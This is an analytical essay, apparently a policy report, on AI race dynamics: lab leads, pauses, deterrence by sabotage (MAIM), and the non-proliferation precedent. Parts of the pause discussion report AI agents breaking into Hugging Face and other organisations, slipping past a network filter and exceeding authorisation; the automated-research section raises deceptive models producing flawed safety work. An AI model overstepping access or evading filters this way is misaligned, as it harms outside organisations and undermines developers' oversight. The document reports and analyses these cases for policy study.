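Supporters of getting there first want a careful developer to race until its systems are nearly dangerous, then slow down, make them safe and still finish first. In the formal models of a race, a bigger lead allows the leader more caution. Whether the plan would work in practice depends on how big the leads are and whether leaders would use them for safety work.

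### How long a company could stand still

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models that led between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks.

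Epoch's figure of seven weeks understates a company's lead because it measures how long a model stays in first place, even if the company's own next model replaces it. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced o1-mini. A company considering a halt needs to know how long a rival would take to beat its current model. The first rival model to beat o1 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after 98 days. The first to beat GPT-5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, after 103 days, although OpenAI had released a slightly better model of its own in between. About three months is therefore a fairer estimate.

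Even that is rough, because Epoch treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. Epoch also can't score unreleased models. A company with a strong one may be further ahead than outsiders realise, but its rivals may have unreleased models too.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models trail by more, an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. This test favours the open-weight model, which only had to come out ahead in 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months.

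Epoch also measured the gap in points, which averaged eight. It reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Their developers have probably tuned them to the public tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models on hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network, it did about as well as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models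 released in the first nine months of 2025. By October 2026 Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts six to seven months behind on hacking.

The gap between the United States and China is largely the same gap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that it had ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, with a mean of seven. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Several groups have results for this model, and they differ a good deal:

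| Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | How far behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | About 2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | At least 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | About 8 months |

CAISI is an American agency and might like to find an American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. Eight months is probably the best estimate of the lead in the spring of 2026.

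The lead has changed since then, though it is hard to say by how much. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". It also reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world rankings in July to ninth by mid-September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and American developers were making distillation harder. That forecast depends on the new restrictions continuing to work.

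These estimates give the time since the leaders were where the follower is now, but a leader that wants to stop needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60. After a jump like that, the follower may need much longer than 3.4 months to catch up, unless it makes a similar one.

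### What a halt would cost

If a leader stops and everyone else keeps the same pace, its lead shrinks by a month every month. A developer with a four-month lead that halts for six months ends up two months behind. Here are some other combinations:

| Lead at the start | After a 3-month halt | After a 6-month halt | After a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.4 months behind | 4.4 months behind | 10.4 months behind |
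| 4 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
| 8 months | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind |

A developer with a four-month lead can delay reaching the danger point by at most four months if it still wants to be first, whether it stops or slows down. At half speed, its lead lasts eight months, but it makes four months' progress in that time.

The other developers might not keep the same pace during a halt. Some of them learn from the leader's models through distillation, so they would have less to copy if the leader stopped releasing new ones. If this halved their speed, a four-month lead would last eight months. But a halt could also send customers, investors and staff to the companies that were still working, which would speed those companies up.

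The size of the lead also depends on who else stops. If a single American company stopped, it would have perhaps three months before another overtook it. If all the leading American companies stopped together, their nearest rivals would be Chinese companies, which would take about eight months to overtake them. An agreement among American companies would therefore give a careful developer more time than it is likely to gain by getting further ahead of the others.

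### Whether developers spend their leads

Anthropic has used a lead for safety at least once, by delaying a release. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and that selected partners had already been using it to find and fix such flaws before the public got access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the delay helped.

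The lead was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Fixing flaws can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Slowing development is harder than delaying a release, and Anthropic has become less willing to promise it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

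This condition follows from the argument for getting there first, because a careful developer that stops without a lead lets somebody else do so. But developers have most reason to cut corners in close races, so Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a pause would be most useful. Somebody also has to judge the lead, and the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show that such judgments can differ widely.

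Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| Developer | What it stopped | What had happened | How long |
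|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for release | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same break-in | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
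| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot | No fixed end |

(The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to incidents during the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.)

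At the end of September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This case is closer to what the argument requires, because OpenAI acted on a test result. But a developer can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so a shelved release doesn't necessarily slow the race.

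None of these companies had a secure lead when it paused, which counts slightly against the claim that a developer needs a lead before it can stop. It is also encouraging that they gave up time and money in a close race. But the pauses with a known end lasted weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time, so neither can have lost much ground to the other. The pauses don't show whether a developer with a year's lead would spend it on safety or on getting further ahead.

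### How large a lead would be enough

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for an extra year or two. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If that lead is eight months, it is four to 16 months short of the year or two he wants. The rest would have to come from a bigger lead or from China slowing down too.

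How the lead grows affects how much time governments have to prepare. If American companies added four months to their lead by working faster, then spent those months on a longer halt, they would reach the danger point on the same date as before. They would have four more months to study advanced models, which is worth something, but governments would have no extra time. If chip controls instead delayed China by four months, American companies could reach that point four months later and still be first.

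Officials might never decide that the lead is big enough to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be and getting no clear answer. Many of them worry about China's other advantages, even when tests show American models ahead. Qian thinks most of these would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn it into computing power without enough advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

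Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for not slowing down. The missile gap makes this believable, since the American build-up continued after the gap turned out to be imaginary. Still, some of the hesitation to slow down is reasonable. An official who trusted DeepSeek's own tests would think America had a two-month lead, and could not safely plan a six-month halt.

### Knowing when to stop

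A developer also has to stop before it builds the dangerous system, but not so early that it uses up its lead working on systems that may not have the problems it needs to solve.

AI progress sometimes comes in large jumps instead of small steps that would give a warning. AISI has tested models since 2023, and two of the largest jumps it has seen in hacking ability came in a single month. A developer that expected steady progress could pass the danger point between one model and the next.

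Formal thresholds help only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed them. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September, and two days later it began to release the model with restrictions on its hacking abilities. The restrictions may have been enough, but crossing the threshold did not lead to a long halt.

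A cautious developer could stop regularly to check. With a four-month lead, it could pause for one month after every two months of progress, but the lead would be gone after eight months of progress. If the danger point were a year of progress away, the developer would reach it with no lead left. More frequent checks would use up the lead sooner.

The alternative is to wait for something to go wrong, which is roughly what happened in August and September 2026. That works as long as the first serious failure is visible and survivable. It also requires people to stop when they are closest to success, which hardly anyone on the Manhattan Project did.

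### AI systems that do safety research

A short lead would allow more safety research if AI systems could do much of the work. Suppose they make the leader's safety research *a* times as fast, and the follower has no such help. A lead of *L* months then allows *L* × *a* months of research at the ordinary pace. With a four-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the leader could do more than three years' work before the follower caught up.

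The obvious reply is that the follower can use AI as well, to make its models more capable. If that work goes *b* times as fast, the follower closes the gap in *L*/*b* months, and the lead is worth *L* × *a*/*b*. For a four-month lead, this gives the following amounts of safety research, in months at the ordinary pace:

| Speed-up of the leader's safety research | Follower gets no speed-up | Follower works 3 times as fast | Follower works 10 times as fast |
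|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 12 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 40 | 13 | 4 |

If AI speeds up the leader's safety work and the follower's capability work equally, the leader can do exactly as much safety work before the follower catches up as it could have without AI. Automated research helps only if it speeds up the leader's safety work more than the follower's capability work.

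The leader has an advantage in safety work because its AI is better. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that rule, a model eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long. During a halt, the leader could also give its researchers the chips it would otherwise use to train the next model.

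But capability research is probably easier to automate than safety research. An AI system that tries to raise a test score can check whether the score went up, while people often disagree about whether a safety method works. If people still had to do a quarter of the safety work, such as checking the results, AI could make safety work overall at most four times as fast. Models also seemed weak in the summer of 2026 at some abilities that research needs. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game repeatedly and found little sign that they learned from experience, although newer models may do better.

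A leader that stopped because it was not sure its AI was safe would then rely on that AI, or a slightly older one, to find out. A deceptive model could produce flawed safety research that looked sound. Using an older, weaker model reduces this risk but gives up some of the leader's advantage.

This is another reason to follow Ord's advice and do safety work throughout. A developer that had not already learned to check its AI's research would have to spend part of a four-month halt learning how.

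## Whether a leader could keep others from catching up

A developer could spend its whole lead on safety and build a system that behaves as it should, only for a careless rival to finish a dangerous one months later. The case for getting there first therefore depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else. Some supporters think this would be easy because superintelligence would make its owner too powerful to resist.

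### How big the prize is

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claim. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, he writes that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would mean "complete dominance". His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq had roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition and plenty of time to dig in, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000.

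Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years becomes a gap of 20 to 30. The same multiplication shows how much his conclusion depends on the speed:

| Lead | Gap at the usual speed | Gap at 3 times the speed | Gap at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 months | 2 years | Under 7 years |
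| 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |

The United States was about eight months ahead of China in AI in the spring of 2026. Research would have to go 30 times as fast as usual to turn that lead into 20 years. Aschenbrenner thinks such a speedup is plausible, because AI systems that improve themselves might go from human level to far beyond it within months. But his case depends on either that speedup or a much longer lead than the United States has.

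The table also covers only research, not building the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build them quickly. James Fearon, who wrote a chapter of Perry World House's collection, expects long delays, because a new weapon requires production lines, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. He thinks the biggest military gains may go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry, which depends more on its politics than on its AI.

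Horowitz and Kahn think that AI's value rises by degrees, while a bomb's is all-or-nothing. In AI Frontiers, they compare AI to the combustion engine and the machine gun. This comparison assumes that AI improves gradually enough for followers to stay within reach of the leader, which might not be true of superintelligence.

A technology whose value grows gradually can still give one side dominance. The guided bombs, stealth aircraft and tank sights of the Gulf War had all improved by degrees, and together they produced a rout. But gradual value complicates prevention, because there is no single threshold like getting the bomb. A government that wants to keep a country from getting too much AI has to decide how much is too much, and keep revising its answer as its own systems improve.

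### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

The biggest weakness in Aschenbrenner's example is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Fearon prefers the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Nobody invades it, and it has not given up its weapons programme despite America's enormous military superiority. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army. Fearon compares ordinary wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

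To escape this, the owner of a superintelligence would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop all of them from arriving. Aschenbrenner thinks both would be possible. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the launchers, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024 as an early example, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. Although this was a great success against conventional weapons, the same rate would let through three of 300 nuclear warheads.

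A first strike has the same problem. Suppose the attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. It would destroy all of them only 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an operation beforehand, so even a superintelligence would struggle to work out its odds of success.

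The rival can also make the task harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, or hiding submarines in lakes that no enemy navy can enter. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, expects AI to help states find weapons but also to help them hide their own, for example by running underwater drones that imitate the sound of a submarine. He thinks a decisive advantage might be brief and hard to recognise at the time, which would make it very hard to use.

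Fearon says his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, but it does depend on rivals having time to respond, and very fast progress would give them less. But most of his countermeasures use existing technology, so a worried government could start on them long before anyone had a superintelligence. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the weapons.

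Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They think humans speculating about how superintelligence could be used to disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) also takes the opposite view to Fearon's, and notes that military planners have long considered using nuclear weapons to cripple an enemy's nuclear arsenal.

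Fearon has the better case about any weapon that people can describe today, and nobody can say much about the others. But a president who orders a disarming strike has to be almost sure that it will work, while a rival only has to suspect that it might work to put its forces on alert or start hiding bombs. So the leader could easily frighten its rivals without gaining the power to control them.

### The day after

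Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who want America to race what it would do with its lead if it got AGI a year before China. In this scenario, China now knows that AGI is possible, has a fair idea of how to build it, and starts a crash programme.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists several things America could do if it built AGI first. It could hack the Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to ban them and bomb those that continued, sell China a share, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. He doubts that the racers have chosen one. In his view, asking the AGI for a better idea doesn't count as a plan if the government has already ruled out every plan the AGI could carry out. He compares this to 1945, when the United States had the bomb but no agreed way of keeping the Soviet Union from getting one.

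Force is the most direct way to keep others from catching up, but it would work best against the countries that matter least to the race. The United States could probably stop a small state without nuclear weapons from building large data centres, though even the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 did not clearly end its nuclear programme. The United States could not do the same to China without risking retaliation against American cities. Threats also face the auction problem, because a government that believes its independence is at stake will accept more risk than one that wants to protect a lead. The leader might argue that a carelessly built superintelligence threatens its survival too, in which case both sides would accept very high risks.

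Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it has to go on indefinitely. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of a rival's AI chips, a 100-day training run would take 112 days. A superhuman hacker could presumably do better, but the rival could cut the power when it noticed, go back to a saved copy of the model and disconnect its machines from the internet. If sabotage permanently halved the rival's speed, a one-year lead would last two years, which would help the leader but wouldn't stop the rival from catching up.

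### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is also open to the losing side, which has more reason to act before the race is over. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals because the state could lose control of the system, endangering everybody, or keep control and perhaps dominate everybody else. The paper therefore expects rivals to threaten sabotage, escalating from covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres or on targets unrelated to AI. It expects this threat to deter each state from making its own bid, and to give governments a way to demand inspections of one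 another's projects.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a careful developer to get there first. The more convincingly its supporters describe the dominance it will win, the more reason they give China to attack before it wins it. Being careful doesn't help much, because care addresses only the danger of losing control, and a perfectly obedient American superintelligence might alarm Beijing more than an unreliable one. The careful developer is supposed to use its lead to pause near the finish, but a pause would leave its data centres open to attack for several more months, so it would need to let China see that it had really stopped.

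David Abecassis examines the idea in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has no objection in principle to enforcing limits on AI by force. Abecassis's complaint is that this version would not work. He lists seven things that deterrence needs:

| What deterrence needs | What Abecassis finds |
|---|---|
| No way to the forbidden goal without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because a model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research |
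| A red line that the other side can monitor | Weak, since even developers can't predict what a new model will be able to do |
| A red line that both sides understand | Weak, since progress comes in small steps |
| The means to carry out the threat | Enough to delay a project, probably too little to stop it |
| The will to carry it out | Uncertain for open attacks, though escalating gradually might demonstrate it |
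| A cost greater than the prize | Unlikely if the threat is only of delay |
| A government that responds to costs | Uncertain, because leaders might be cautious or might gamble |

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. He expects that to take months, and thinks other states could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replies that it might go much faster, and that a line so close to the end leaves no room for mistakes. The line is also hard to locate. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of the same process.

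Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that a state can demand them only by threatening to attack projects that cross the line, and that it can't tell which projects those are until it has inspectors.

Rehman, who wrote a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy* with Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, is pessimistic about detecting a superintelligence because of what happened in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. A superintelligence would leave no debris to collect. Mutual assured destruction is very different, because it requires a government to detect only incoming missiles.

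Abecassis worries that threats would escalate because sabotage is weak. In tabletop exercises he has taken part in, America and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He has not seen even military strikes halt AI development in a game, though he warns that this is a small sample and that players aren't governments. If sabotage can only cause delay, a state that thinks world dominance is within reach will accept the delay. The other side then has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets outside AI, and the scheme begins to look like an ordinary path to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if developers protected their projects well against hacking, only missile strikes would be left to threaten, which they consider dangerously unstable.

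Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One of their objections, which Abecassis shares, is that governments may not see far enough ahead to consider anything so aggressive. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they expect national security officials to understand the stakes. They say that if a state let AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because they too would suffer if that state lost control.

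That is a reasonable answer about motive, but it does less to show that officials would recognise the moment when it came. Those who did might disagree about whether it justified a war.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney describes the original proposal as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop one another. If it is a forecast, showing that MAIM would be unstable doesn't refute it, because states do destabilizing things. The critics' arguments don't justify racing either. If sabotage is too weak to deter a bid for dominance, a frightened rival may still try it, find that it hasn't worked, and turn to something more violent.

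Abecassis would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to see. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, would have governments agree on safety standards first, and allow threats of force only as a last resort against a state that clearly broke them. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes tempting partly because no such standards exist. Both proposals require an agreement, or at least a shared understanding, before anyone has won the race.

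### Chips and payments

Export controls could be a milder way to hold a rival back, but the leader would have to keep the rival short of chips even after it had learned how to build a superintelligence, and the rival would already own many. China has an estimated 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about 19 times the 145,000 needed to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, China has enough for one such run at a time. A superintelligence might need far more chips, at least at first, but better algorithms would keep lowering the number.

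Horowitz and Kahn therefore treat export controls as a way to gain time, and say what matters is how a country uses it. If controls only extend the year Gwern asks about, his question remains open. Controls may also make war over Taiwan more likely, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China has less to lose from a halt in production if it can't buy them.

To keep others from catching up, Aschenbrenner proposes offering the losers a deal. Once America was clearly going to win decisively, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on its own AI. He compares this to how non-nuclear states received help with civilian nuclear power for renouncing the bomb, and calls a lead followed by such an offer "the only path that's been shown to work".

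The nuclear record doesn't quite support that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came long after the American monopoly had ended, when the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons and also wanted the treaty. Aschenbrenner's timing is also unfortunate, because he would make the offer just when the rival had most reason to attack. He himself warns that the losing side will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the lead becomes permanent.

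China would also have to believe the promise. A country that can be disarmed at any time has only the winner's word that it won't be, and the winner may have a different president in four years. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make commitments they can't break, which would change this, though no one has shown how. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because America would still want something that China could refuse. But America would also be giving up more, since it might otherwise have won the race.

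### Strengthening defences first

The leader could also let others catch up, and use the time before they do to reduce the danger from the capabilities they will gain. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this with AI's hacking capabilities. Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos first, and OpenAI restricted what the public could do with GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's head start over OpenAI lasted less than a month, but that may not have mattered much, since OpenAI could also restrict what its customers did. The arrival of an open-weight model as good as Mythos was a more important deadline, because nobody could restrict what its users did. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on hacking. With that lag, the abilities Anthropic held back in April would be available to anyone by October or November 2026, and Astra's by about March or April 2027.

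Half a year is enough to fix a lot of flaws, but many hospitals, water companies and small firms take longer than that to install a fix. The developer also has to choose the right defenders. For example, after Hugging Face was broken into, it could not get Anthropic's closed models to do much of the work.

Biology would be harder. Fearon thinks it obvious that if AI let anyone design a deadly and highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He can only hope that AI would also be very good at designing vaccines. People would still have to test the vaccines, manufacture them and vaccinate billions, and six months is a short time for that. Brundage expects an intermediate period in which only the most capable models give attackers much help, and wants common rules on testing and open release to prolong that period while societies prepare.

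Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base a national strategy on this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI by becoming more resilient and developing ways to counter its adversaries' AI weapons, no matter how fast the technology moves or who is ahead. Mueller also co-wrote the MAIM commentary with Rehman and others.

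Defence doesn't require anyone's permission, and most of it threatens nobody. China loses nothing if American hospitals become harder to hack. Missile defence is an exception, as Poseidon shows, because a shield makes it safer for its owner to attack. Governments can pay for vaccines and software repairs now, whoever ends up winning the race. A careful leader adds early warning and some months of access to the best tools, which helps, but much less than the power to stop everybody else would. And defence does nothing about the danger that a careless rival will lose control of its own superintelligence, unless the defences are good enough to stop one.

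### Who would hold the power

All this may be too pessimistic, and a superintelligence might be able to stop every rival project in the world. To do so, its owner would need to monitor every large data centre, be able to shut any of them down, and keep this up for as long as the danger lasted. Aschenbrenner argues that if a dictator had such a system, robot soldiers and police would obey one person, lie detectors would find dissenters, and the coups and uprisings that have ended other dictatorships would become impossible. He concludes that the democracies have to win.

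But an elected leader could have a robot army too. Fearon cites a study of "AI-enabled coups", by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company builds a workforce of AI systems that are loyal only to one person, perhaps secretly. Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, and any would-be dictator has to worry that enough of them will. AI systems trained to obey would remove that worry. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone will find it hard to resist using this power. He puts his hope in the American constitution, but its framers assumed that ambitious people would need other people's cooperation.

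Fearon thinks that if AI could give people godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them. The argument for getting there first therefore assumes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to stop China but not powerful enough to overthrow the republic that controls it, and nobody has explained why that would be so.

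Gwern asks those who plan to race who the "you" in their plans is. The people who won the race because they were careful might not decide what to do next, just as the Manhattan Project's scientists did not. The government would probably be even less willing to accept a refusal from a company that had built the most powerful weapon in history than it was to accept one from Anthropic in 2026.

It would also be frightening if no one could stop dangerous projects, especially if a few people with a rented server could start a pandemic. Several governments could share the power to inspect and shut down data centres, with each able to stop the others from misusing it. That would be safer than leaving the power to the winner of the race, but the rivals would have to agree, and they would want something in return.

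## The political bargain behind non-proliferation

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others would follow as bombs became cheaper. By 1973 only China and Israel had joined the four countries that already had the bomb. India tested one in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including Pakistan and North Korea, which McNamara had not listed.

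### Why most countries did without the bomb

McNamara's forecast was typical for its time. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, had written in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it could. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that forecasters thought the obstacles to proliferation were technical when they were largely political. About two dozen countries still have some of the ability to build a bomb but have chosen not to build one.

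After India's nuclear test, the exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under international inspection, which made a bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to build. But Sweden, Germany and Japan had the industry to make the materials themselves, and they didn't build a bomb because they didn't want one badly enough.

One reason was protection by an ally. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons as long as they did not build their own, and the Soviet Union kept its allies from building theirs. The protecting powers also applied pressure, as when the United States pushed South Korea into cancelling the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in the mid-1970s. Countries outside the alliances risked sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

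Domestic politics also played a part. Sweden's governing party was so divided over the bomb that it kept postponing a decision, and the country eventually signed the treaty instead. Argentina and Brazil had rival nuclear programmes under military rule, but let each other's inspectors in after civilians took over.

Robichaud thinks a shared norm against having the bomb may have mattered more than any of this. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region, so each could be surer that its neighbours were not building them. The norm's effect is hard to measure, though, because most of the countries that followed it also had a powerful ally or no serious enemy. The countries that built a bomb after 1963 mostly had dangerous enemies and no nuclear-armed ally they fully trusted, which suggests that protection was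 a large part of why other countries did not build one.

A country that wants a bomb mainly wants to be safe, and an ally with a bomb can help with that. An ally can't replace AI in the same way, because countries also want AI for economic growth and better medicine. They would give up far more by abstaining. Nuclear power, by comparison, provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn point out in AI Frontiers.

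Nobody could offer such protection to the United States or China either. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers agreeing to limit the development of a powerful military technology when they had no substitute for it. Major powers agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but they already had a better deterrent in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway.

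### The treaty's promises and its record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, as long as they don't help anyone else get them. The other members give up the bomb and accept inspection, in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice.

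These terms are openly unequal, and several countries refused them. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Still, membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975 and is now about 190.

Some members cheated. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, Romania secretly extracted plutonium, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, but they apply only in countries that accept them, and about 140 had done so in 2023. A member can also enrich uranium for civilian use and come very close to a bomb without breaking any rule.

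The promise to disarm has been kept least well. The United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. The world total is now around 12,000, but the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. China is expanding its arsenal and has added 350 missile launchers, according to the Arms Control Association, which also reports that the American government estimates China's warheads in the low 600s.

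No new country has tested a bomb since North Korea did in 2006, but the treaty was under strain by 2026. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it. Iran stayed in the treaty, had its nuclear sites bombed in 2025, and then suspended cooperation with inspectors. North Korea left, built bombs, and has not been attacked. These cases may well discourage a government considering a similar bargain over AI.

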